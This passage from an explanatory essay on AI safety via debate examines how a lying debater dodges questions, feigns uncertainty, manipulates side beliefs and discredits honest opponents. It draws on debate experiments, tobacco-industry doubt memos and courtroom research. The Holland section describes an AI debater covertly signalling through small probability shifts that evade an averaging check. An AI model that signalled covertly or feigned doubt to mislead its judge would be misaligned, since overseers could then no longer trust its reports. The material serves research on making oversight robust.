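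The decision makes sense as a rule about criminal punishment, but it relies on questioners noticing when an answer misses the question. Rogers and Norton's experiments on dodging suggest that listeners often don't notice, particularly when the answer is on a similar subject. Even the lawyer who questioned Bronston, a professional with time to prepare, moved on without pressing him for a direct answer.

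### What does a verified quote prove?

A verified quote proves that the words appear in the source. This is enough to stop some of the tricks used in film and television advertising. Promotional material for *Lost* quoted *Vanity Fair* as calling the series "the most addictively awesome television show of all time", but left out the words "confusing, asinine, ridiculous" from the magazine's phrase. A system that checked the quotation word for word would have rejected it.

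An advert for *Live Free or Die Hard* shortened "hysterically overproduced and surprisingly entertaining" to "hysterically... entertaining". A debater could have verified the two fragments separately, but their position numbers would show the gap between them, as they did in the *Muck Man* consultancy.

Neither check would catch the advertising for the thriller *Se7en*, which quoted the critic Owen Gleiberman as calling it "a small masterpiece". He had used that exact phrase, but about the opening credits, and he gave the film a B−.

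Length limits also make it harder to quote honestly. The favourable sentence about homeopathy is about 80 characters long, and the warning after it is about 200. Under the New York limit of 250 characters, even a scrupulous debater would have had to cut some of the passage, but an opponent could have quoted the whole warning in one speech.

Some quotes mislead even in context because the speaker is lying. Pashkov's line about favouring disturbances near the United States is in the story, but he says it to the two Cubans he is about to frame.

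Seeing more quotes didn't make judges harder to fool. Michael and colleagues found that human consultants supplied 402 characters of new quotes per round, more than the 362 that two debaters supplied between them. Consultancies revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% for debates. Yet judges learned far less from consultants, gaining 0.01 bits per round versus 0.09 in debates. These figures measure the rise in the judge's probability for the correct answer, on a scale where going from 50% to 100% is one bit. The gain in consultancies was small because the misled judges cancelled out most of what the others learned.

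Michael and colleagues think consultants quote so much because nobody has reason to believe them without quotes. In a debate, a claim can become credible without a quote if a well-informed opponent has had the chance to refute it and hasn't.

In a debate, the opponent can also quote the passage that the liar left out. In a consultancy, the judge hears from only one expert and has to think to ask for it, as the lawyer who questioned Bronston had to. Withheld evidence contributed to about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong. Judges in the New York experiment agreed that consultancies felt considerably harder than debates, and they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying outright or withholding part of the story.

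Software might do a small part of the opponent's job. Song, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, trained a language model to recognise when a quote in a headline changes what the speaker meant. They look for a quote with the same meaning in the body of the article, and if there is none, the headline is suspect. Today's much stronger models could probably make this comparison more reliably. In a debate, a similar tool could warn the judge when the sentences around an excerpt change its meaning. It would help less with a decisive passage 20 pages later, because finding that passage requires understanding what the dispute is about.

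### When every claim is true

The OpenAI team introduced recursion to counter evasion, but at first it made a liar who used only true claims harder to answer. The honest debater had to pick one claim to dispute, and none of them was wrong.

Suppose the question is whether the used car from the experiment is reliable. The liar answers yes and says that the car drives smoothly and that it started last week in severe cold. Both claims are true, so if the honest debater disputes either one, the rest of the debate will be about a point on which the liar is right, and the honest debater will lose.

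Barnes and Christiano call their solution meta-debate. Every round includes an extra question: given the questions and answers in this round, which answer is better? The honest debater can accept both of the liar's claims, choose this question as the next topic, and then argue that a smooth drive and one cold start don't make a car reliable if it has broken down twice in a year.

The liar now has to respond to the breakdowns. Denying them would be a false claim, which the honest debater can dispute like any other. The liar could instead offer more true statements, such as that a mechanic fixed the car both times. The honest debater can then ask whether those statements support the answer, which brings the debate closer to the real disagreement about how much two repaired breakdowns matter.

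A judge can probably settle that for a car. It is harder in physics, where a layperson may understand each statement about an iceberg but not see what they imply together. The debaters then have to break the implication into more steps, which can make the argument very long. A liar can also use the extra question against a sound argument, by accepting all its claims but denying that they imply the conclusion.

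Meta-debate also works only if the honest debater knows the fact the liar left out. This is more likely when the debaters are two copies of one AI model than when they are two people.

### What else does the judge learn?

Meta-debate protects the answer to the question under debate. But a judge also forms beliefs about other things, and Holland and colleagues study how a debater could influence those beliefs without causing a wrong verdict.

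In one example, a debater argues that a bridge is unsafe. This is true, so the debater deserves to win, but they also want the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Many sets of evidence would prove the bridge unsafe, so the debater picks one that also hints at poor maintenance.

The opponent has little reason to object. It is trying to show that the bridge is safe, and gains nothing by proving that a design fault caused the damage instead. So competition normally exposes a misleading selection of evidence, but not on side issues.

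Holland and colleagues illustrate the same freedom with a program that has to find any one marked entry in a long list. Every marked entry is a correct answer. If three-quarters of the marked entries are in the first half of the list, a program that searches at random will return one from that half three times out of four, so anyone who sees the answer learns a little about where the others are. The program can also send a signal deliberately by searching one half more often, while still giving only correct answers.

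In a debate with cross-examination, a debater can signal in a similar way through the probabilities it reports. To reveal the answer to a yes-or-no side question, it adds a small amount Δ to every probability if the answer is yes and subtracts Δ if it is no. Holland and colleagues prove that a small enough shift hardly affects the debater's chance of winning. Over T rounds, the information available to the judge grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it amounts to a substantial part of the answer.

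This proof covers only shifts smaller than 1/(16d), where d is at least 150 and increases with how sensitive the computation is to errors. With d at 150, the limit is about 0.04 percentage points, and even for shifts close to that limit, Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million rounds. No debate between people could last that long, but each round in this model settles a single bit of a computation, so a long piece of work by an AI system could contain a great many rounds.

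To catch such shifts, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average error over the last W reports, in which random errors mostly cancel out but a constant shift doesn't. This check can detect shifts as small as 1/(d√W), so averaging over 256 rounds can catch a shift of 1/(16d). With the check, a debater who defends a true claim without shifting its reports wins at least 60% of the time, while one who uses a detectable shift wins at most once in 150 debates.

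A cleverer debater could avoid this check by shifting some reports up and others down in a pattern that keeps the average error close to zero. Holland and colleagues accept that their defence limits only the strategy they studied.

Holland and colleagues' theorems also measure how much a debater reveals, which isn't the same as how much it deceives. If neglected maintenance really did damage the bridge, a judge who works this out has learned something true. But a debater could use the same freedom to suggest something false. They mention this possibility but prove nothing about it. They cite 2026 research by Hu and others in which language models manipulated beliefs without making directly false claims.

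The judge can guard against this by treating a verdict as an answer to one question only. If it matters who neglected the bridge, that question needs its own debate, in which an opponent has a reason to dispute the answer.

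## How does a liar use feigned uncertainty?

A liar can avoid answering a damaging question by saying that they don't understand it, that they don't remember, or that nobody knows the answer yet. Honest people say these things too, so a judge can't treat any of them as proof of bad faith.

An opponent has to expose each kind of feigned uncertainty differently. If someone claims not to understand a question, the opponent can reword it. If someone claims not to remember, the opponent can look for a record. If someone claims that a settled matter is still open, the opponent can dispute that with evidence.

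### Pretending not to understand

In OpenAI's iceberg debate, the liar dodged the question of whether melting ice of uneven density would leave the water level unchanged. The liar asked what "the density varying" meant, and whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant. According to Barnes and colleagues, the liar was only pretending not to understand, in order to stall.

The request for clarification looks reasonable, because density that varies from place to place may or may not change the average. But the answer is the same either way. Floating ice melts into exactly the weight of water it displaced, so the level of a tub of fresh water doesn't change whatever the average density is. An honest debater who noticed the ambiguity could have answered "yes, in both cases", which is shorter than the liar's question.

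A judge who suspects this tactic can ask whether the answer depends on the clarification. A judge who doesn't know the physics can't check the reply. But a liar who claims that the answer depends on the clarification has to explain how, and the honest debater can dispute the explanation.

The dodge took the liar very little effort, but the honest debater had to use part of the next short statement to explain a question that was already clear. The liar had also asked about a supposed inconsistency, which the honest debater could not ignore without looking evasive.

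### Pretending not to remember

Forgetting is a common excuse in court, because a questioner can't inspect a witness's memory. Lewis Libby, chief of staff to US Vice President Dick Cheney, told a grand jury in 2004 that he had forgotten Cheney telling him about a CIA officer. He said the information had seemed new when a journalist mentioned it a month later. The journalist testified that they had never discussed her, and several officials described discussing her with Libby before then. A jury convicted him of perjury and obstruction of justice in 2007. Without those witnesses, prosecutors would have found it very hard to show that he remembered.

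Claiming to have forgotten is a much weaker excuse in a written debate, because the transcript preserves every statement and both debaters can reread the source. A debater could still claim not to remember what it meant by a statement from several rounds earlier. Cross-examination deals with this by questioning a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement, so forgetting is no longer a plausible excuse.

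### Manufacturing doubt

The best-documented case of people pretending that a settled matter is open comes from the tobacco industry. A 1969 document from the American cigarette company Brown & Williamson proposed putting defensive text into cigarette advertisements. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes its most famous line, "Doubt is our product". The document presented doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" about smoking and disease in the public's mind, and as a way to establish a controversy. The controversy would then give the company an opening to present its own "real facts".

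Three years later, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying organisation, wrote a memo to its president about the previous two decades. SourceWatch reproduces a passage in which Panzer describes a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Expressing doubt was safer than denying the link, because a company that denied it would have to explain why smokers get lung cancer so much more often than other people. By only expressing doubt, the company could leave that explanation to its critics.

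Panzer also listed "encouraging objective scientific research as the only way to resolve the question". This sounds like something any scientist would support, but it doesn't commit the industry to accepting any result, and the industry can ask for another study after each one. The most direct test would assign thousands of people at random to smoke for decades, and no ethical researcher could run it. Insisting on that standard of proof, which lets a person stay unconvinced forever, is an example of the "impossible expectations" in FLICC.

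An honest opponent can ask the doubter to say in advance what evidence would settle the question. Someone who is really unsure can usually name something researchers could find out. A liar must either name something too, and risk that the evidence turns up, or admit that no realistic evidence would be enough.

The tobacco industry's own papers indicate that it feigned doubt. According to PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, a 1963 memo by Brown & Williamson's general counsel shows that top executives knew about the dangers of smoking by the early 1960s. *Tobacco Explained* (1999), a collection of 1,200 quotations from internal documents, dates the industry's understanding that its product caused cancer to the 1950s.

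It is harder to tell how well the strategy worked. In the pages shown in *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge*, Panzer called it brilliant and said it had helped win important battles, but he also said that the industry's standing with the public had deteriorated and would get worse. He was proposing a new public relations campaign, so he had reason to stress both the industry's past successes and its current trouble.

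The tobacco industry later also used doubt to defend itself against lawsuits. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the historian Robert Proctor describes companies arguing that "everyone knew but no one had proof". The companies could then blame smokers for taking a known risk and still claim they had nothing to confess because the risk was unproven.

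### One expert on each side

To make a settled question look open, a liar may need only one dissenting expert. Critics call it false balance when a news report gives that expert as much space as someone whose view nearly the whole field shares.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether exact figures would protect people from this effect. He told 402 people how a panel of leading economists had voted on one of four statements. The panel strongly supported two of them. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules, and only 2% disagreed. The panel was divided on the other two. For example, 38% agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed. Half of the participants saw only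 the percentages, while the others also saw one comment from an economist on each side.

The comments made people see less agreement among the economists on well-supported statements, but made little difference on divided ones. People who saw the comments were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough on the well-supported statements to guide government policy. But when Koehler asked people how many of another 20 economists would agree, the comments had no statistically significant effect on their estimates. The comments may have changed people's general impression of the panel more than their reading of the numbers.

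The dissenting comments were weak objections. The economist who disagreed about the carbon tax complained that both policies were ineffective, which doesn't imply that the tax is more expensive. Most of the panel (86%) agreed with another statement, that letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers. The dissenter wrote, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose." Readers apparently noticed that two experts disagreed but didn't check how strongly.

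Koehler had found a similar effect with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten films, and some also saw an excerpt from the best and worst review of each. In the version where participants had to rate every excerpt they saw, those shown the best and worst reviews rated the critics' agreement at 2.53 on average, compared with 3.63 for those who saw only the counts. Participants shown two middling reviews instead gave an average rating of 4.48. The choice of two quotations can therefore make experts look more divided or more united, even to readers who also see the full count.

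In studies about climate change, feigned uncertainty has shifted people's answers by a few percentage points. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, gave some of their 714 American participants a mock news article that presented the views of mainstream scientists and then those of scientists who reject human-caused warming. Participants who read it estimated that 63.5% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming, while those who didn't estimated 68.9%. The true figure is about 97%. The article had no statistically significant effect on whether participants themselves accepted climate change.

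A third group read about the 97% agreement before reading the same article, and their average estimate was 86.1%. Imundo (2021) reports that a statement about the weight of the evidence also works after people have read the dissenting view. Without such a statement, dissent lowered the perceived consensus whether or not the dissenter was an expert.

These results don't necessarily contradict Koehler's, because the comparisons differ. Everyone in his experiments knew the exact figures, so he could measure how much the two comments weakened the figures' effect. In the climate studies, most people started with an estimate that was far too low, and the correct figure raised it by more than the dissenting view lowered it. People who had just read "97%" still ended up 11 points below it.

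Other misinformation can also weaken people's belief in a correct figure. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, reanalysed an experiment in which everyone learned about the 97% agreement. A week later, about half of the participants saw a discredited petition that claimed signatures from more than 31,000 American scientists. They estimated the agreement at 82.7%, compared with 89.6% among the others.

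Adding more honest speakers doesn't seem to help. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people, mostly German students, a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease. A speaker who opposed the vaccine demanded an impossible standard of safety and suggested a conspiracy. Some viewers saw three guests on each side, while others saw five supporters of the vaccine and one opponent. Both versions made viewers less willing to get vaccinated, and the five-to-one majority didn't reliably protect them, even when every guest spoke. Replying directly to the opponent's arguments reduced the damage, as did a short warning about false balance before the discussion.

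If the judge of a debate has independent information about the answer, such as a survey of experts, that information should stay visible throughout. Koehler's results suggest that hearing both sides may still move the judge somewhat towards the middle.

### Why a judge can't simply punish uncertainty

Feigned doubt is useful to liars, but honest experts are also often unsure, even when they know the answer to the main question. Penalising every debater who claims to be unsure would therefore penalise honest experts too.

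Barnes once played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She knew that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, because any difference would make a perpetual motion machine possible. She argued the other side from Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, which seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. A penalty for saying "I don't know" would have punished the honest debater for telling the truth and encouraged that debater to invent a flaw, which a well-informed opponent could then expose.

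A judge can't infer much from how many claims a debater disputes. Barnes and colleagues point out that a liar with a 10% chance of winning benefits from raising any objection with a better than 10% chance of success. A liar who is losing badly will therefore dispute claims they privately accept.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Debaters can express real doubt more precisely by stating probabilities, but the obvious scoring rule, which picks whoever was closer to the truth, rewards exaggerated confidence. Suppose both debaters know that a certain kind of claim is true 98% of the time. If the honest debater says 98% and the liar says 99.99%, the liar is closer whenever the claim is true, so the honest debater loses 98% of the time for admitting a 2% doubt.

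Barnes and Christiano, who give this example, solve the problem with a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest probabilities, like the rule for judges in the New York experiment. Each debater scores log₂ of the probability they gave to what turned out to be true.

| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater (98%) | log₂ 0.98 = −0.029 | log₂ 0.02 = −5.644 |
| Liar (99.99%) | log₂ 0.9999 = −0.000 | log₂ 0.0001 = −13.288 |
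| Honest debater's lead | −0.029 | +7.644 |

The claim is true 98% of the time and false 2% of the time, so the honest debater's average lead is

0.02 × 7.644 − 0.98 × 0.029 ≈ 0.12 bits.

The liar still comes out slightly ahead on 98 claims in 100. But when a claim is false, the liar loses more than they could gain on 260 true ones. The loss is so large because the honest debater put the chance of a false claim at 2%, while the liar put it at 0.01%, 200 times smaller.

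The rule also penalizes feigned doubt. A debater who knows that a claim is 98% likely but says 50% scores −1 whatever happens, which is 0.86 bits worse than the −0.14 they would average by answering honestly. The rule doesn't force honest experts to bluff, because an expert who is only 70% sure does best by saying 70% and would score about 1.1 bits lower on average by claiming to be 99% sure.

Probabilities for separate claims can still give the wrong impression of an argument. Suppose the liar says that A and B are both true, and that together they refute the honest answer. The honest debater is sure that A and B can't both be true but doesn't know which one is false. If the honest debater gives each a 50% chance, a judge who treats them as independent will put the chance that both are true at 25%. Barnes and Christiano therefore have debaters answer each question on the assumption that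 their opponent's earlier answers were correct. The honest debater can then give A a 50% chance, and B a 0% chance if A is true.

### Where scoring stops helping

Someone has to check whether the claims are true, and has to check many of them. In the example above, the liar is still slightly more likely than not to be ahead after 34 independent claims, because there is about a 50% chance (0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.503) that none has turned out false. The honest strategy should earn more over a long training run, but the exaggeration will usually go unpunished in a single debate that settles only a few claims.

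When nobody can independently check the answer to a debate question, debaters' stated probabilities may have to be scored against the judge's decision, unlike weather forecasts, which can be scored against the next day's weather. The scoring rule then rewards debaters for predicting the judge. If judges accept a false claim 70% of the time, a debater scores best by giving it a 70% probability, even if they know it is false. Scoring can't correct a judge's systematic errors, because it treats the judge's decision as the truth.

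The penalty for feigned doubt also has to be larger than the reward. A liar who loses 0.86 bits by pretending not to know something will keep pretending if this wins them a much bigger reward for the final verdict. A single answer of 50% scores −1 whether the debater is ignorant or lying, so the judge can't tell which from the score.

Scoring rules don't apply to doubt about what a question means. When the liar asked what "the density varying" meant, there was no claim for either debater to assign a probability to. Someone first has to choose a meaning, or the debater has to give a separate probability for each plausible one. For the uneven ice, two probabilities would have been enough, and they would have been the same. If a question has dozens of possible readings, a liar can keep asking which one the opponent means without ever stating a probability.

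## How does a liar discredit an honest opponent?

A judge who can't check an argument may try to decide which speaker to trust instead. A liar can then win by making an honest opponent look dishonest, biased or careless, without answering anything the opponent has said. Lawyers have long used this tactic in court, and American defence lawyers are allowed to use it even against a witness they know is telling the truth.

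### Cross-examining a truthful witness

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Wade* (1967), Justice Byron White wrote that a defence lawyer who can confuse a witness, "even a truthful one", will normally do so. Police and prosecutors must try to establish the facts, he wrote, but a defence lawyer must defend the client, innocent or guilty. White accepted confusing truthful witnesses at trial because it forces the state to prove its case, which protects innocent defendants. But he thought such conduct often had "little, if any, relation to the search for truth", and he didn't want it to begin at police line-ups. That was partly why he dissented from the majority's decision that a defendant has a right to a lawyer at a line-up held after indictment.

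White quoted Jerome Frank's account of the advice in handbooks for trial lawyers. Rapid questioning can ruin the testimony of an honest but over-cautious witness. A lawyer can also provoke an irritable witness into losing their temper or tempt a vain one into exaggerating. These traits have little to do with whether the testimony is true, but they can make a witness look unreliable.

The main argument for letting lawyers discredit a witness they know is truthful is that they often know it because their client has confessed. If lawyers then went easy on the witness, clients would learn to hide things from them. Criminal courts also accept that some guilty people will go free, because they consider convicting an innocent person worse. Critics reply that the jury may lose the only good evidence on the point that decides the case. Prosecutors have less freedom to discredit truthful witnesses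 because their job is to see justice done, not just to win.

None of the arguments for the practice applies to debate, because neither answer starts with an advantage, nobody's liberty is at stake, and the judge only wants to know which answer is right.

Rule 3.4 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, on which most states base their own, limits insinuation. It forbids a lawyer at trial to allude to anything that admissible evidence won't support, so a lawyer needs a factual basis for a damaging question. But the rule does little to protect the over-cautious witness, because a lawyer can confuse someone with well-founded questions.

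### When the question does the damage

In a mock-jury experiment, 105 people read about a rape trial in which the cross-examiner, without offering evidence, asked a question that implied something bad about a witness's reputation. For some readers the witness was the victim, and for others an expert. The witness either denied the suggestion or admitted it, or the lawyer on the witness's side objected.

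The question significantly lowered the expert's credibility with readers, even when the expert denied the suggestion or the court upheld the objection. It didn't change how credible readers found the victim, but each version had at most about 18 readers on average, so the experiment could have missed a smaller effect.

*Where Leading Questions Can Lead* (Swann, Giuliano and Wegner, 1982) suggests that observers treat a loaded question as a kind of evidence. They know from ordinary conversation that people who ask such questions usually have a reason, so they assume the questioner has evidence. If that is right, a rule against baseless questions makes them rarer but also gives jurors a better reason to believe the ones that are still asked.

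An honest debater is in much the same position as the expert, since the judge relies on both for knowledge the judge lacks. Simply denying an accusation may therefore not undo it. Unlike a juror, though, the judge in a debate can ask the accuser for evidence straight away.

### Making an honest witness change a correct answer

Hostile questioning can also lead honest people to contradict themselves. Zajac and Hayne showed this in 2003 with five- and six-year-olds who had taken part in a staged event. The children first answered straightforward questions about it. Later, an interviewer questioned them in the style of a defence lawyer, trying to talk them out of their answers, and children gave up correct answers.

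The same method also made nine- and ten-year-olds less accurate. In another experiment, young children who had visited a police station faced the hostile interview either within days of the first interview or eight months later. Their accuracy fell in both cases, so fading memory can't be the whole explanation.

The questions in real trials are often similar. *Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012), a review of research on child witnesses, describes cases in which lawyers suggested that it had been too dark to see a face, or asked whether anyone had helped the child remember and why the child hadn't told an adult the same night. According to *Intermediaries and cross-examination resilience in children*, transcripts from Australia, England, New Zealand, Scotland and the United States show that lawyers rely heavily on leading, repeated and complex questions.

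Repeating even a neutral question can lead a child to change an answer. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020), in *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions*, found that four- and five-year-olds were more likely to do so when the person asking again seemed to know the right answer. A teacher who repeats a question usually means that the first answer was wrong, so it is sensible for a child to infer this in a classroom. The child may infer the same thing in court when a lawyer repeats a question simply to get a different answer.

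Hostile questioning exposes some lies, but it can also make honest people take back true statements. *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports* describes an experiment in which researchers coached one group of children to report a misdeed they hadn't seen and another to deny a misdeed they had seen. A third group saw the misdeed and received no coaching. Most of the coached children lied in a first, friendly interview. Cross-examination then led them to tell the truth more often than a second friendly interview did. But it also led uncoached children to take back true allegations, and it made children less accurate about neutral events.

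A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the first answer was false. The judge needs to know how the questioner obtained the change. That experiment tested the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore's praise of cross-examination. Wigmore had also warned that an intimidating manner could produce answers that don't reflect what a witness knows, and White quoted this warning in *Wade*.

The OpenAI team's version of cross-examination could have the same problem. A liar could question copies of an honest debater, hoping to get two contradictory answers. If the honest debater is a language model that tends to agree with whoever presses it, a few leading questions might produce them. Asking several fresh copies one neutral question would remove most of the pressure, since no copy would know that anyone had asked before. The judge should also see every answer, so the liar can't pick out the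 two worst.

Honest debaters could also practise rejecting false premises. In *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules*, children were 85% accurate with appropriate questions but 59% with suggestive ones. Under suggestive questioning, children who corrected the interviewer were more accurate, while those who gave replies such as "I don't know" were less accurate. The children weren't assigned these responses, so the more accurate ones may have remembered more and felt surer of themselves.

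### Attacks on character and motive

A liar can also attack someone's reputation without questioning them. Ralph Barnes, Heather Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, compared such attacks with criticism of the evidence. They gave 439 American college students a series of scientific claims, each from a named researcher. One was that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. The claims were invented or obscure, so the students had little other information to judge them by.

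Some claims appeared alone, and others came with a sentence attacking the study, the researcher or both. Students then rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). They were told to judge whether the claim was true, not whether they approved of the researcher. The table shows how far average support fell compared with when the same claims appeared alone.

| What students read about the study or researcher | Fall in support (points) |
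|---|---|
| The researcher fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 |
| The researcher fabricated data in this research | 0.70 |
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 |
| The researcher had worked for a company that benefits from the claim | 0.59 |
| Colleagues consider the researcher sloppy | 0.15 |
| The researcher's degree is from a university with low standards | 0.07 |

The differences among the first four were not statistically significant, and neither of the last two had a reliable effect. Ralph Barnes and colleagues had expected fabrication in the study itself to do the most damage, followed by a flaw in the study. Instead, a paid consultancy hurt a claim about as much as a missing control group, although being paid doesn't make a result wrong. From this and a second experiment with 199 adults, they concluded that personal attacks may do as much harm as criticism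 of the evidence.

The students may have been reasonable. Someone who has fabricated data before may well do it again, which matters to a reader who can't inspect the study. The attacks also differed in how credible they sounded, because an official investigation had established the misconduct in the fabrication examples, while "sloppy" was only the opinion of some colleagues. So the experiment can't show that people ignore attacks on competence in general. An investigation that found serious incompetence might have done just as much damage.

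Personal attacks appeal to liars because they require no knowledge of the evidence. A liar has to understand a study to invent a convincing flaw in it, but anyone can allege that a researcher was paid. None of the researchers in the experiment got to reply, and a reply might have reduced the damage.

People often present an attack on someone's character as a fair question about expertise. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* describes how a personal attack can look reasonable by imitating legitimate criticism of an appeal to authority. One way to tell such an attack from legitimate criticism is to check whether the attacker applies the same standard to both sides. *Establishing a taxonomy of potential hazards associated with communicating medical science* lists questioning people's qualifications among the tactics used against health communicators, and notes that the attackers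 are typically less sceptical about their own side.

Most of these attacks would be pointless in a debate between two copies of one AI model, because both have the same training, the same record and the same incentive to win. The remaining attack is to accuse the opponent of lying in the debate itself, and the rules can make that accusation very valuable.

### The rule against lying

Irving and colleagues wanted judges to punish a debater whose opponent had exposed them as misleading, even if the debate then left the original question unanswered. The New York team describes this rule as an automatic vote against anyone caught lying.

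The rule that one exposed deception loses the debate helps a short debate settle a large question. Suppose Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading. The judge may still be tempted to believe the convincing point. If Bob could still win, Alice would have to refute everything he says, and every claim he added would make the debate longer. Under the rule, she only needs to refute the misleading claim that is easiest to expose.

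But the same rule gives the liar a second way to win, even without a good case for the wrong answer. They can find one false statement by the honest debater, even one that doesn't matter to the question, and make it look like a lie. If the honest debater makes 13 factual claims and has a 2% chance of getting each one wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98¹³, or about 23%.

The liar will also say false things, and the rule applies equally to both debaters. But the liar knows which of their own statements are false, so they can word them to be hard to check, or mislead with true statements instead. Honest debaters don't know where their mistakes are, so they can't protect them in the same way.

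### What happened in New York

Michael and colleagues dropped the rule because human debaters misread things and judges can't always tell whether someone has lied. They told judges to estimate how likely each answer was to be the one marked correct. Judges still punished obvious lies, and this sometimes helped the wrong side. For instance, a dishonest debater could benefit by convincing the judge that the honest one had lied.

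A simple misreading discredited the honest debater in a debate about what the title of *Jupiter's Joke* meant. In the story, a man called Casey has to visit scorpion-like creatures on Jupiter. The correct answer was that the joke is that the creatures are less dangerous than people think, and the wrong one was that they are tricking Casey and plan to steal his emeralds and hold him for ransom.

The honest debater said that the emeralds were already on Jupiter, so they couldn't be Casey's. The opponent quoted a passage that placed the emeralds on Mars and accused the honest debater of lying. The honest debater immediately admitted the mistake and said they had read the passage too quickly. The judge still asked them to "reconcile the lie", but the judge's confidence in the correct answer rose from 35% to 50% that round.

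In the next round, the honest debater admitted the mistake again. The judge then wrote that this was the second time the debater had been "caught in a flat-out lie", and ended up 90% confident in the wrong answer. The judge may have counted one mistake twice, or included an earlier quote that had seemed suspicious. The location of the emeralds mattered a little, because the honest debater had used it as an objection to the ransom story. But losing that objection didn't add any support for the ransom story, and the opponent had already conceded that there was no direct evidence for it.

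In the debate about *Stalemate in Space*, the honest debater actually lied by inventing a second woman to blame for a killing. The lie was already part of the argument when the judge moved to 75% for the correct answer, so it didn't hurt at first. Over the next two rounds, the opponent asked who else could have been on the balcony where the killing happened, and the honest debater defended the invention with a quote about an unrelated prisoner. The judge's confidence in the correct answer fell to 33% and then to 1%.

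The honest debater could have admitted that Evelyn fired the gun and still argued that she had fooled Perat. The line they had quoted from the story, that he accepted her "at her own face value", had nothing to do with the killing. By defending the lie, they let the opponent shift the debate from trust to the murder.

Discrediting the honest side didn't always work. In a debate about *Cosmic Yo-Yo*, two debaters argued over why a woman called Starre could claim an asteroid. The honest debater quoted her explanation that small asteroids belong by common law to whoever is on them. The dishonest debater replied that Starre was lying to avoid a marriage, and that the honest debater was lying too by saying she had no reason to lie. The judge asked for evidence, got none, and went from 85% to 99% confident in the correct answer.

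In a debate about *The Princess and the Physicist*, the dishonest debater tried to discredit the opponent in advance by telling the judge to be "super skeptical" of any definitive quote from the other side, because it would probably lack context. After reading just the opening statements, the judge noticed that only one debater had offered an argument and moved to 75% confidence in the correct answer.

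The accusations worked when the honest debater had actually said something false, and failed otherwise. That is encouraging, but it comes from only a few transcripts, some of which the researchers picked because they were interesting. Exposed falsehoods by the honest side contributed to only about 8% of the judges' wrong decisions, or roughly two debates.

### Strict or lenient?

How much an exposed falsehood should count against a debater depends on how often honest debaters say false things. Suppose 60% of liars and 10% of honest debaters are caught in a false statement. If the judge knows nothing else, a debater who is caught is 86% likely to be the liar. A rule that makes any debater caught in a falsehood lose automatically treats this likelihood as certainty. If only 1% of honest debaters are caught, the figure rises to 98%, and the rule rarely penalizes an honest debater.

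This is roughly why Michael and colleagues expect punishing exposed lies to become more useful as debaters get better. But better debaters may also be better at making accusations. AI critics trained to find errors sometimes report ones that don't exist, and a judge who can't tell real errors from invented ones shouldn't automatically penalize either.

Strictness also affects how debaters argue. If there is no penalty for getting caught, a liar can make a false claim, withdraw it when the opponent objects and try another. Irving and colleagues point out that a losing debater has a particular reason to gamble in this way, because under a win-or-lose verdict a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one. They suggest that the judge could give a graded score instead, so that debaters gain nothing from risky moves that lower their average score.

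A penalty for withdrawn claims can therefore be much smaller than losing the whole debate and still discourage lying. Suppose a false claim gains a liar 10 points if nobody catches it, and the opponent catches 80% of such claims. The liar then gains an average of 2 points per false claim. A penalty of 2.5 points for each claim caught and withdrawn cancels this gain, and a higher one makes lying lose points on average. An honest debater who misreads a passage would lose about 3 points instead of the debate. If opponents caught only 20% of false claims, the penalty would have to exceed 40 points, which would be too harsh to be lenient toward honest mistakes.

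A debater who keeps defending a false statement after the opponent has disproved it should be penalized far more than one who admits the mistake. Without that rule, the honest debater in *Stalemate in Space* would have had no more reason to back down than a liar. The rule would also have treated the debater in *Jupiter's Joke*, who admitted the mistake at once, much better than the judge did.

Irving and colleagues also suggest that a new pair of agents could make each round's statements, with the judge scoring each pair separately. An agent would then gain nothing by defending a misstatement made by an earlier agent on its side. But the judge would have to rate individual statements, which can be harder than deciding who won. For example, a novice can count the score at the end of a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes.

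For debates between people, leniency towards admitted mistakes seems clearly better than an automatic loss. Honest people make too many mistakes for an automatic loss to be fair, and it gives them a reason to hide their errors. It is easier to justify for AI debaters that hardly ever misread their source, as long as the judge can check an accusation of error.

Debate rules could make that check easier by requiring a factual basis for accusations, as courts do. An accuser would have to quote the false statement, quote the passage that contradicts it and explain how the correction affects the answer. In *Jupiter's Joke*, the opponent could have done the first two but would have struggled with the third. In a physics debate, there may be no passage to quote, and the judge may be unable to tell who is right about the alleged error. The accusation alone is then almost no evidence, because the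 honest debater and the liar can both make it.

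## Which features of presentation sway judges?

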